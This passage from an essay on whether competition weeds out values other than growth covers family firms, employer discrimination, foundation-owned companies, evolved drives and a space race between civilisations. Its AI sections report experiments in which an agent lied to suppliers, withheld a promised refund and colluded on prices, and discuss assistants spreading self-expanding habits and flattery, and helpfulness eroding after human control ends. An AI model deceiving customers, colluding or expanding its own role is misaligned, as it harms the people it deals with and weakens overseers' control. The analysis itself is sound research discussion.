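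The wish to pass a firm to an eldest son is an example of a value that does lower efficiency. Syverson describes a survey by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen of more than 700 manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Management was worse in family firms where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job, and Britain and France had enough such firms to lower their average management scores noticeably. Being at the 75th percentile for management rather than the 25th was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 per cent higher productivity. A founder who knows this and still appoints his eldest son is giving up profit for the sake of a value.

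Firms that faced more competition were better managed, but this could be because badly managed firms had closed or because managers had tried harder. Backus (2020) developed ways to separate these explanations in the concrete industry, and found that competition makes existing plants more productive but found no evidence that it removes more of the weak ones. In that industry, competition seems to work more by putting pressure on existing firms, as with Alexander's fish farmers, than by selecting among them, as with his rats.

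### Employers who pay to discriminate

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed that some employers have a "taste for discrimination", meaning that they will give up income to avoid hiring members of another group. This taste is ugly, but it is a value in the same sense as the spender's love of paintings. An employer who turns away good workers because of their race must pay more for equally good ones, so rivals without the taste should grow faster. Kenneth Arrow later concluded that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive".

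In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Pager (2016) tested this on employers in New York City. In 2004, trained young men with equivalent fictitious résumés applied in person for jobs at 170 businesses. White applicants got a callback or an offer in 31 per cent of cases, Latino applicants in 25 per cent and black applicants in 15 per cent. Pager found 139 of the businesses in a commercial database and checked which were still listed in 2010, after the financial crisis.

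| | Employers | No longer in business by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against the black applicant | 33 | 36% |
| Did not | 106 | 17% |

The difference was statistically significant, and it remained about as large when Pager controlled for the size, assets and industry of each business. But only about 12 businesses closed in the first group and 18 in the second. If four of those 12 had stayed open, the rates would have been 24 and 17 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Because Pager tested each employer only once, some in the first group may have had an innocent reason for their choice. Such errors would tend to hide a real link, so the true difference could be larger than Pager found.

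It is less clear that discrimination caused the closures. Pager suggests that employers who hire on gut feeling may also invest that way, in which case bad judgment would explain both the discrimination and the failures. Bad judgment would still have driven discriminators out of the market, but their taste for discrimination would itself have had little effect on their profits.

Studies of sex discrimination are also mixed. According to IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)*, Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner found in 2014 that companies with fewer women than their industry's average tend to be less likely to survive. Pager describes an earlier study of American manufacturing by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, in which plants that employed more women were more profitable, especially if they faced little competition. That fits Becker's theory,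 since employers with little competition can afford to discriminate. But over five years the plants with more women grew no faster and were no less likely to change owners, so the employers who discriminated seem to have given up profit without falling behind, at least for that long.

Becker's prediction also depends on who has the taste for discrimination. If customers prefer to deal with white staff, an employer may earn more by discriminating, and competition will then favour discrimination. Even if the employer bears the whole cost, new employers with the same taste can replace those who fail. Nearly half a century after Becker's book, about a quarter of the New York employers in Pager's sample still discriminated.

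### Firms that belong to foundations

Some firms have pursued aims other than profit for more than a century. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it has controlled his brewery since the 1880s. The physicist Ernst Abbe founded the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 to own a German maker of optical instruments, and his statutes gave its workers paid holidays, pensions and a share of the profits. In 2004 Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared large Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations performed no worse than the rest. Economists might have expected them to be badly run, because no shareholder gets rich by improving them and nobody can take them over.

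The sample is not random, because founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful, and the foundations whose companies failed are mostly forgotten. Even so, these firms show that a charter can preserve an aim for several generations in a competitive industry.

They manage this partly because competition between firms hardly depends on how owners spend their dividends. If Carlsberg pays 40 per cent of its profits to a foundation that funds laboratories, and a rival pays 40 per cent to shareholders who spend it on yachts, both breweries have the same amount left to invest. Carlsberg would fall behind only if the rival's owners took less out. Abbe's benefits for workers are more vulnerable to competition because they raise the cost of each lens, though attracting better workers could offset that cost.

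The Carlsberg Foundation's wish to keep control eventually hindered the company's growth. Its charter required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's shares, which limited how much money the company could raise by issuing new ones. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule so that it needed a majority of votes but only a quarter of the capital, and Carlsberg issued shares the following year to help buy part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up some safeguards to compete with larger rivals, but it continued to fund science.

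Non-profit firms can also last by drawing on outside resources. More than half of American community hospitals are non-profit, and many compete with hospitals run for shareholders. The non-profit hospitals pay little tax and receive gifts. Their survival is consistent with Friedman's argument, because he accepted that outside money could keep a firm going.

### When a costly value ruins a firm

The danger to a firm that does not maximise profit depends first on its profit margin. If an owner's values cost 2 per cent of sales, a supermarket that would otherwise earn 3 per cent loses two-thirds of its profit, while a drug company that would earn 30 per cent on a patented medicine loses one-fifteenth. Margins that wide usually last only while something keeps competitors out. Once the patent expires, rivals can copy the medicine and cut the price, and the same 2 per cent cost may then put the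 company out of business.

Outside finance can increase or reduce the danger to firms that do not maximise profit. If firms can grow only from their own earnings, a rival with a slightly higher return may need decades to overtake an established firm. A rival that can borrow or sell shares may do it in a few years. A firm that itself needs investors' money must offer them the going return, which leaves less for its owner's other aims. But an owner with money from elsewhere can support an unprofitable firm until that money runs out.

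A firm's failure also does less to remove its owner's values than an animal's death does to remove its genes. The owner of a bankrupt bakery may still love the seaside, and may open another bakery or teach apprentices to close in August. An owner who sells a profitable firm can keep her values and spend the proceeds on them. Competition between firms therefore affects how people can earn money much more directly than it affects what they want to do with it.

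## People follow evolved drives, while AI agents can pursue growth directly

What people want to do with their money depends partly on desires that evolved long before money existed. A baker who closes her shop in August to go to the sea does so because she likes it there, without considering whether the trip will help her leave more descendants. She is an adaptation executor, meaning that she acts on drives that served reproductive fitness in the past, without aiming at fitness itself. An AI agent need not act on such drives, because its owner can tell it to make a fortune grow and it can look for whatever does this best.

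### Old drives in new conditions

In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides criticised colleagues who explained people's current behaviour by how many descendants it brings them. They argued that past selection built the mechanisms behind our behaviour, and that these mechanisms keep working the same way whether or not they still help us reproduce.

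The taste for sweet food is an example. Our ancestors rarely had enough sugar, so those who liked sweet things ate better and left more descendants. People still like sweetness now that chocolate is cheap and overeating is a bigger danger than hunger. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if tastes adjusted to serve fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

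People seem to follow their evolved drives for their own sake, not because they aim at fitness and are mistaken about how to get it. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, and people who learn this still want it, many of them because it has no calories.

Contraception separates sex from having children in much the same way, as C. G. Darwin pointed out. Sexual desire and parental feeling used to be enough to make people have children, so selection did not have to make people want as many descendants as possible. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, adds that people know they could have more children, because they know couples of ordinary means who do, but few copy them.

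People can hold non-adaptive values because the drives they follow can outlive the conditions that made those drives useful. Selection removes these values slowly, because a better-suited drive has to arise by chance and then spread through births and deaths. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that overeating became a problem too recently for evolution to have changed our taste buds much. If one person in a thousand had an inherited dislike of contraceptives, and people with it left 10 per cent more descendants than everyone else, the dislike would take about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, to reach half the population.

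In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom expects such a dislike to evolve eventually, along with less interest in long education, but only if conditions stay the same long enough. Conditions have kept changing since industrialization began.

Evolved drives supply most of people's goals, but people use their intelligence to find ways to satisfy them. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of hunger. Evolution made the writer hungry, and he worked out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

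### Could anything maximise fitness?

Tooby and Cosmides thought that a creature which maximised fitness in all circumstances would displace all other life, but that no such creature could exist. Fitness depends on what happens long after a decision, so any creature has to rely on cues, and a cue that is reliable in one environment can mislead in another. For example, children who grow up together usually feel no sexual interest in each other as adults. Among our ancestors this prevented incest, because children who grew up together were mostly siblings. In Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up in small groups, it made them avoid suitable partners.

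Symons compares a mind whose only rule was to maximise fitness to a chess program whose only rule was "win". Such a program would have no way to choose a move. If the comparison holds for AI, an agent whose owner tells it only to "grow" would have no way to choose its actions either.

Chess programs have since weakened the comparison. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and a score for winning, but no advice on how to play. It played tens of millions of games against itself and within a day was stronger than the best existing program. It did this without examining every possible sequence of moves, of which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says there are about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chess program only has to find better moves than its opponent, just as an AI managing a fortune only has to do better than rival owners.

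An AI that manages wealth also has an easier cue to follow than an animal does, since it can check an account balance every day. But it can't practice by replaying a century of economic growth, the way AlphaZero could practice by playing as many games as it needed. An AI told to make a fortune as large as possible in 300 years would have to judge its progress by something like yearly returns. Yearly returns can mislead it as sweetness misleads people, for instance if the investments with the best returns are also the most likely to fail in a crash.

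### What an owner gains from an agent that searches

Even an imperfect search is much faster than natural selection. Suppose there are ten ways to invest a fortune, and each of ten families follows a different one out of habit. The best way will spread only as the other nine families fall behind, which may take generations. An AI can estimate the results of all ten, try the three most promising with a little money, and move the whole fortune into the best one within a year, abandoning the other nine without anyone having to go bankrupt.

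Before AI, owners could leave standing instructions for their wealth, but a written rule, like an evolved drive, can keep prescribing the same behavior after conditions change. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent at interest to young craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship and to grow for 200 years. Apprenticeships later died out and lending dwindled, so the managers had to find other uses for the money. Boston's fund ended with about $5 million and Philadelphia's with about $2 million. An AI with the same aim could have looked for new borrowers as soon as the old ones became scarce.

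An AI agent that searches also need not have the drives that distract people from growth. A founder who means to reinvest everything may fall in love, tire of work or take up sailing. Such distractions make even sincere human expansionists unreliable, which partly protects the spender in the two-owner case.

But the instructions still come from people, who follow evolved drives. Most owners want money for comfort, status or their children, so few will ask for growth alone. An owner who wanted to maximise reproductive fitness could ask an AI to arrange for thousands of children through sperm banks and surrogate mothers, but hardly any rich people show interest in this now. AI therefore makes the few people who want to maximise something much better at it, without turning everyone else into maximisers.

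### Three ways an AI could come to seek growth

An AI may pursue growth **for the sake of something else**. An owner who wants a cathedral in 300 years might tell an AI to invest until then, or might only describe the cathedral and leave the AI to conclude that it should grow rich first. Bostrom has argued that money and power help with so many goals that intelligent agents will probably seek them whatever their final goals are. Thorstad replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

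That is a good reply to the claim Thorstad is targeting, that AIs will seize power from humanity. The dream-time argument requires a much weaker assumption, because the reinvestor in the two-owner case gets ahead without robbing anyone, and a scrupulous AI could do the same. Whether saving for a cathedral puts its owner at any disadvantage against pure expansionists is a separate question.

An owner may instead give an AI **growth as its final goal**. The AI would then not treat anything the fortune could buy as a reason to stop growing it. Even an owner who is not an expansionist might do this. For example, someone who wants security for a disabled brother might tell an AI to make the family fund as large as possible, then die without saying what the fund is for. An AI that understood its owner would probably ask about the brother, but the owner could answer only while alive.

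Growth-seeking could also **spread among AIs without anyone choosing it as a goal**, as Hendrycks feared. Suppose one version of an office assistant tends to finish its work by proposing another task for itself. Customers use it a little more, so its maker earns more and bases the next version on it. After many versions, assistants might have a strong tendency to expand their own use. Like us, they would be adaptation executors, acting on habits that had led people to copy earlier versions, and they might keep doing so even after the habits stopped being useful to anyone.

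### Does selection for usefulness prevent this?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who wrote *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks AIs will not want to dominate us because, unlike living things, they have no stake in their own survival. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, and selection has given them inner signals that warn them of danger before it kills them. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, before the poison can act. An AI stops when its power fails and does nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from users, who keep the systems that serve them well and abandon the rest.

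People decide which AIs to copy, and this is a good answer to the worry that AIs will pursue growth nobody asked for. An AI could acquire a drive to expand only if something rewarded it for expanding, and customers would have a reason to switch away from an assistant that wasted their money to enlarge its own role. Natural selection offers no such protection, since nobody selects wild rats to serve someone else's interests.

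But users select for what pleases them, which is not quite the same as what helps them. Heylighen concedes that AI systems tend to flatter people, and that chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, with terrible results. If flattery can spread because people like it, even though no user asked for it, an AI's tendency to propose more work for itself could spread the same way. People would also have less control over AIs that earned their own money and paid for their own computing power. Those AIs could spread by being profitable, even if no user found them helpful.

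Selection for usefulness gives much less protection when the owner has asked for growth, whether as an end in itself or as a means to something else, because the AI is then useful by expanding the owner's fortune. Companies that sell AI to investors will make it better at earning money because their customers pay for that.

Another of Heylighen's arguments does apply to growth as a final goal. Living things judge a situation by many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to what matters. A machine that judged everything by its effect on one quantity would have endless possibilities to consider. Before making a paperclip, for example, it might have to plan for termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. Heylighen concludes that forcing an AI to maximise one thing would make it less creative and less intelligent, even in pursuing that goal.

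If so, pure expansionists would have worse AIs than owners with broader aims, and might grow more slowly. But an AI can use what it has learned from human writing to think of promising plans, and still choose among them by expected profit. Fund managers already use their knowledge of what people enjoy and fear to pick investments, without having to enjoy the same things.

### How steadily AI agents pursue a goal

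Experiments from 2025 and early 2026 suggest that an AI told to maximise something does not automatically become a maximiser, though models improved quickly over that period.

In "Vending-Bench" (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had AI models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, more than twice as much as the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered. In one run, a model treated the machine's $2 daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

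Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office in a similar test that year. Claude lost money over about a month. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes below cost, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15. Anthropic suggested that training Claude to be helpful had made it too eager to please customers. This supports Heylighen, since an AI selected to please people was bad at maximising profit. But by the end of 2025, newer models with better tools and procedures had mostly stopped losing money.

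In February 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a harder version of its simulation, telling it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model made about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It also lied to suppliers, promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay, and agreed with rival sellers to keep prices up. Thorstad reports that an older model, GPT-4o, refused even to consider giving everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. Both results could be typical, since a model might reject a monstrous plan and still lie when its owner asks only for money. Claude may also have treated the simulation as a game, in which case it might be more honest with real customers.

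"Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents" (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal when they are then exposed to competing ones. The best agent did so almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some extent. "The Hot Mess of AI" (Hägele et al., 2026) examined whether models err in the same direction each time, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or differently from one attempt to the next. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their mistakes varied.

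Inconsistent mistakes are less of an obstacle to growth than they may seem, because an owner can run the same agent ten times and follow the most common answer, which removes many random errors. The reinvestor in the two-owner case also needs only to earn ordinary returns and not spend them, and an untouched savings account does almost as much. Keeping a fortune growing for centuries is harder, because laws, currencies and owners change. Andon Labs's simulation doesn't test this, since it covers a single year.

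## Whether value-stable AI makes expansion cheap for any values

An owner who wants a cathedral in 300 years can invest exactly as a pure expansionist would until building starts. If every owner could wait like this, values would affect what people eventually do with their wealth but not how fast it grows. The third step of the dream-time argument, that people gain share if their values slow the growth of their wealth less than other people's do, would then fail. Few people have ever managed to wait for centuries, but a value-stable AI could do it for them, because it would keep its instructions unchanged over very long periods and pass them on to its successors.

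Most debate about this reply concerns space settlement, because that race would last longest and give small differences in speed the most time to add up.

### Hanson's race between colonists

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked whether aliens could have passed our way without leaving obvious traces. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to oases such as stars. A seed that lands safely uses the local resources to grow and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. Colonists have different preferences, which their descendants tend to inherit. After enough generations, only colonists who travel at the highest speed they can sustain remain at the front.

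Life at the front is wasteful. On average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another, so colonists will put a great deal of resources into making seeds tougher. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives the trip. A sturdier design that halves the danger at every point along the way would raise that to one in a million, making each seed worth up to a million times as much. Colonists who fall behind use up their resources trying to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He admits that he did not look closely at colonists with different values who might follow in a slower wave.

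Ten years later, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described a less bleak possibility. Colonists could occasionally leave a tiny share of their resources to people who stayed put and still keep up with the front, because selection would act against this "only weakly". Those who stayed could fill the empty region behind the front and hold it, since an invasion across interstellar distances would use more resources than it could capture. Most of settled space would then depend on what the fastest colonists chose to leave behind. Hanson calls those choices somewhat arbitrary. If he is right that selection hardly constrains them, they could reflect almost anything the colonists cared about.

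### Shulman's answer

The researcher Carl Shulman made the general case in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts inevitably took nearly everything, the Eudaimonians' values would end up counting for almost nothing. But Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast by putting off the happy lives until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

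The only extra thing the Eudaimonians' probes must carry is a set of instructions. A self-copying probe needs an AI, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman supposed that instructions to create happy lives later would add about a billionth to that. The instructions could simply be to obey messages sent from behind the front, so the Eudaimonians could set off before deciding what they want. Since engines, shielding and factories may weigh far more than the data, he guessed that the instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, which light covers in less than four days. Random accidents, such as meteorite collisions, would matter much more.

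A slowdown this small is harmless only because the race has an end. The universe is expanding, so galaxies beyond some billions of light-years are receding too fast for anyone to reach. In an endless universe, the faster side would eventually surround the slower one, however small the difference. Some geometry shows how much the slower side would keep. If the two start a distance *d* apart and one is slower by a small fraction *ε*, the places that the slower side reaches first form a ball with a radius of about

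*d* / (2*ε*)

The table gives the radius for civilisations that start 10 light-years apart, assuming the faster side's probes can fly straight through the slower side's territory.

| Slowdown | Radius of the slower side's region |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 light-years |
| 1 in a million | 5 million light-years |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion light-years |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

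With Shulman's figure, the ball is so much larger than the reachable universe that the two sides divide that universe almost equally. But a slowdown of one part in a million would leave the Eudaimonians with little more than our galaxy and its neighbours. They would keep much more if the faster probes had to go around their territory. Even so, the reply works only if the disadvantage of carrying values is extraordinarily small, not just small by everyday standards.

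Shulman gave two further reasons for optimism. First, computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so probes should mutate far less than animals do. Second, burning resources to expand faster is most useful early on, when many galaxies are still unclaimed. Eudaimonians would do it too at that stage, because it would increase the total resources they could eventually turn into good lives. They would stop as space filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they settled.

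Hanson mostly agreed. He accepted in a comment that anyone who controlled much of the early frontier could control much of whatever remained unburned, provided they first competed as hard as everyone else. He added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

### Waiting with a fortune

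The same reasoning applies to the two owners. If the spender tells an AI to reinvest everything for 200 years and then buy paintings, the fortune reaches 2.2 million units instead of 298,000 and remains half of the combined wealth. The instruction costs almost nothing. Even if it used up a billionth of the returns every year, the spender would still hold 49.99999 per cent after 10,000 years.

But the spender's share starts to fall once they begin buying, unless the reinvestor's growth has ended by then. Colonists can wait to spend until they have settled the last galaxy they can reach, but an investor on Earth has no obvious point at which to stop waiting. Another century of growth would always let the investor buy more paintings, so one who always waits for that reason will never buy any.

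Waiting also doesn't protect impatient values. Someone who cares only about the next fifty years has no reason to postpone spending for two hundred, whatever an AI makes possible. This fits the market models that Blume and Easley surveyed, in which wealth passes to patient investors. If Shulman is right, competition need not eliminate a love of painting, but it will still favour people who are willing to wait for the painting.

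Anything the spender builds must also be safe from attack. Hanson assumed that settled colonists could defend themselves with few resources, although he thought long-range weapons might still destroy them. If attack turned out to be easier than defence, an owner who stopped arming to build cathedrals would become a target for rivals who had kept arming, so it might never be safe to stop.

### What would keep an AI's values stable

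For an AI to wait thousands of years, its values must survive damage, learning and replacement. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They are much less sure that anyone will do so.

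Storing the values is the easiest part. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a chance of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. A single bit then has a 0.4 per cent chance of going a billion years without flipping. If the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them all to the majority value each day, a whole petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving the billion years intact. Keeping five of these stores in different places would protect the data against earthquakes and fires. This takes 25 times as much storage, which would be a serious competitive disadvantage if all of an owner's data needed it, but only the files that define the owner's goals do.

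Stored values are of little use if nobody can tell what they imply in a new situation. *AGI and lock-in* gives the example of the Bible, whose writers left too little information for us to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. An AI could store far more than a text does, by questioning its owner about thousands of unusual cases or by preserving an entire mind that later AIs could consult.

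The harder problem is that an AI has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a safeguard: reloading the original AI from time to time to check its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Several reloaded copies could also study a question separately and vote. But if all the copies share a flaw, the same argument may mislead them all. An owner could forbid the AI to consider any reasoning that might change its values, but the AI might then miss ideas that would help it compete.

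MacAskill lists other ways for values to persist. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. Stalin, for example, might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. People could design their successors, including their children, to share their values, or alter their own minds so that their values could never change. *AGI and lock-in* notes that death, invasion, rebellion and new technology have overturned past regimes, and argues that advanced AI could remove or weaken each of these threats. But death may have mattered less than people assume. The same report cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years.

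Much of this evidence concerns a different situation from Shulman's race. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about an institution that already dominates the world and can suppress its rivals. They argue that technology is unlikely to favour other values enough to overturn such an institution. But they accept that values could affect who wins when rivals start out roughly equal, as they do in the dream-time argument.

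Stable values also help owners who reinvest, because their fortunes would never pass to heirs who preferred to spend them on paintings. An owner who spent early would then lose share of total wealth more reliably than without such AI. Value-stable AI therefore weakens the dream-time argument only for owners who use it to postpone their spending.

### Rivals that patience cannot match

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they then use those resources. Copying works well against a rival who wants to turn the universe into paperclips, since that rival also needs resources left over to make the paperclips. Carlsmith thinks it may fail against several other kinds of rival.

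Locusts are the hardest case for him, because they don't want to keep anything. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would get colonists to the next one slightly sooner. Eudaimonians will burn it if they expect to gain more than a galaxy's worth of resources by doing so, but Locusts will burn it for any gain in speed. If this makes the Locusts faster by even one part in a million, the Eudaimonians may end up with only a few million light-years of space. If the Eudaimonians burn as much as the Locusts do, they may win the race but have little left to build with. They also can't offer the Locusts a deal to slow down together, as they could with the paperclip maker. How much speed the burning would add depends on engineering that nobody yet understands.

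Other disadvantages can arise without such strange rivals:

- An owner who refuses to lie or steal must refuse throughout the race, and so may grow more slowly than one who will do both.
- The fastest way to grow might itself cause suffering or require tyranny, so that copying it would defeat the purpose of winning.
- Owners who want to keep human beings safe have something fragile to defend, which an enemy can threaten.
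- Owners who don't mind whether their successors share their values can save the cost of making sure.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Reckless owners may move first while careful ones are still thinking, even if the reckless later regret what they did.

Carlsmith concedes that he can choose whichever rival would beat good values, and that real competition may never produce that rival. Shulman doubted that anybody would pay for Locusts, since launching the first probes would take an enormous effort and it would be hard to rally people around mindless replication. But someone might make a Locust by accident. For example, an owner might tell an AI to enlarge a family fund, then die without explaining what the money was for.

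Locusts could also evolve from other colonists if the race lasted enough generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many chances to act, whereas colonists who could travel very long distances would need few generations. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself to settle the stars there. Selection would have few chances to change the colonists' values in two or three steps, so the values of whoever launched the first probes would matter most.

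### Does keeping values stable slow growth?

Some writers on AI ask whether values and competition will "decouple", meaning that competition will stop affecting which values are common. Those who expect decoupling rely on the possibility of waiting. Sceptics answer that an owner who waits must know that every later AI will still have the right goals, and that checking this takes effort. An owner who is happy for any successor to have power can skip the checks, try riskier designs and spread copies more freely. Countries have often founded colonies that later broke away, and some of these became very influential. The sceptics also point out that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that work hardest to control what their members believe.

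Suppose a careful owner spends 1 per cent of each year's returns on checking, while a careless one spends nothing. With returns of 5 per cent, the careful owner grows at 4.95 per cent a year and the careless one at 5 per cent. If they start equal, the careful owner's share falls to 38 per cent after 1,000 years and to 0.7 per cent after 10,000. If checking instead costs a fixed sum each year, the careful owner's share soon stops falling, as it does for a spender who buys one unit's worth of paintings a year.

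Those who expect decoupling think that checking successors' goals will take something closer to a fixed amount of resources. A civilisation that takes stars apart for materials could check its successors ten times over with a tiny fraction of its energy. Even selfish AIs would have good reason to check, because a successor with the wrong goals might attack them. Once AIs had worked out a method, they could reuse it. The sceptics reply that checking gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superhuman AI could probably check a mind like ours in minutes, but might find it much harder to check a mind as capable as its own. If each new generation of AI needs new methods, checking may keep taking more resources as wealth grows.

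But if 0.05 per cent of a careless expansionist's wealth passes each year to AIs that want something else, expansionism loses as much growth as the careful owner loses by spending on checks. Only owners who don't mind what their successors want avoid both losses. Selection would then favour indifference about the future over any particular plan for it, but only until AIs became good enough at copying their own goals.

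Shulman's reply requires AIs that obey their owners and can also pass on their goals to successors using few resources. An AI might carry out every instruction faithfully and still not know how to build a more capable AI that would do the same.

### When AIs must pay to help people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a world where AIs have no owner to keep them loyal. Families of AI systems compete to reproduce, which here means obtaining more computing power for copies of themselves. Each copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to reproduce. Occasionally a failure hits a whole family at once, because its members share the same software and equipment. People then help restore the damaged copies, and prefer those that have been useful.

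Helping people therefore works like insurance. It slows reproduction in normal times but saves some of the family after a disaster. If people always recognise which copies have been helpful, the proportion of helpful copies that selection favours, *f*, is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*h*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster in each generation of AIs, *c* is the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up, and *h* is the AIs' ability to restore themselves relative to people's ability to restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no help at all.

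If *p* is 2 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent and AIs cannot restore themselves, selection favours families in which 20 per cent of the copies help people. That share falls to about 10 per cent if AIs can restore themselves 10 per cent as well as people can, and to zero once they can do so about 20 per cent as well. Even if AIs depend completely on people, helpfulness disappears in this example unless people treat helpful and unhelpful copies correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time. Checking which copies are helpful also takes effort, so people who leave the checking to others may do better than those who do it.

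Lo and Zhao find that human control can make AIs helpful for a while, but their helpfulness gradually erodes after control ends unless people's support continues to favour helpful AIs. This bears on how long the two owners could count on obedient AIs if AIs ever began deciding for themselves which copies to make.

The model's assumptions differ from those of the two-owner case in three ways. First, the model's AIs use their resources to reproduce, while an obedient AI uses its owner's resources for whatever the owner wants. Second, an owner can keep copying an obedient AI, however little it would reproduce on its own. Third, the model's AIs have no foresight. They give up resources to help people now and cannot choose to grow first and help later, whereas Shulman's probes would give up almost nothing until the race was over.

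The model shows why stable values are not enough on their own. A family of AIs can pass on its helpfulness perfectly and still lose ground to less helpful families, because it keeps using resources to help while they don't. Owners whose values take resources to act on face the same problem if they can't postpone acting on them.

### Which values can wait

People lose almost nothing by waiting if they care only about how much of something eventually exists, not when it exists or who enjoys it. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives, great paintings or mathematical discoveries as possible can let an AI expand for as long as growth lasts, then use all the resources it has gathered to create them. The same is true of someone who wants paperclips, so waiting protects bad values as well as good ones.

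The spender who loves painting can wait if they want paintings to exist, but not if they want to look at them before dying. Longer lives would help, since someone who expected to live for a thousand years could put off many pleasures. Other values have to be upheld all the time, such as keeping a promise, praying every day or never using slave labour. Still others protect irreplaceable things, so an owner who cares about a forest cannot let an AI clear it for factories and make up for the loss 10,000 years later.

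Care for the disabled brother can't be postponed either, but spending a fixed 1 unit a year on it would lower the spender's share only to about 44 per cent, as spending the same sum on paintings would. Caring for other people alive now could also remain affordable, provided it costs roughly a fixed sum and richer rivals don't drive up the price of the land and energy those people need.

This works only for owners who are already rich enough. With returns of 5 per cent, an owner who starts with 20 units and needs 1 unit a year spends the whole return, so the fortune never grows. Most people today live mainly on their wages and have little capital to reinvest. Even people with patient values need food and housing now, so if AI took over their work, they would depend on what richer owners were willing to provide.

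## How fast selection on values works

Owners who cannot postpone their spending lose share to those who can, but perhaps so slowly that something else changes the world's values first. The share formula gives a rough estimate of how long that loss takes.

Suppose the holders of some value start with 1 per cent of all wealth, or 1 unit for every 99 that other people own. By the time they own 99 per cent, that ratio has grown by a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so

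years from 1% to 99% = 9.19 / difference in yearly growth rates

| Difference, in percentage points a year | Years from 1% to 99% | Share after the first century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 919,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9,190 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1,840 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 919 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 306 | 17% |
| 10 | 92 | 99.6% |

A rare value takes much longer to spread. With the same one-percentage-point difference as between the two owners, holders who start with a millionth of all wealth need about 920 years just to reach 1 per cent of it.

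When owners spend different fractions of their returns, the change in their shares of wealth depends on how much the economy grows, however long that takes. Suppose one owner spends a fifth of the returns and another reinvests everything. The spender's share of their combined wealth falls from 99 to 1 per cent while the reinvestor's fortune doubles about 66 times. At 5 per cent a year, each doubling takes 14 years. Faster growth would shorten that time without changing the number of doublings required.

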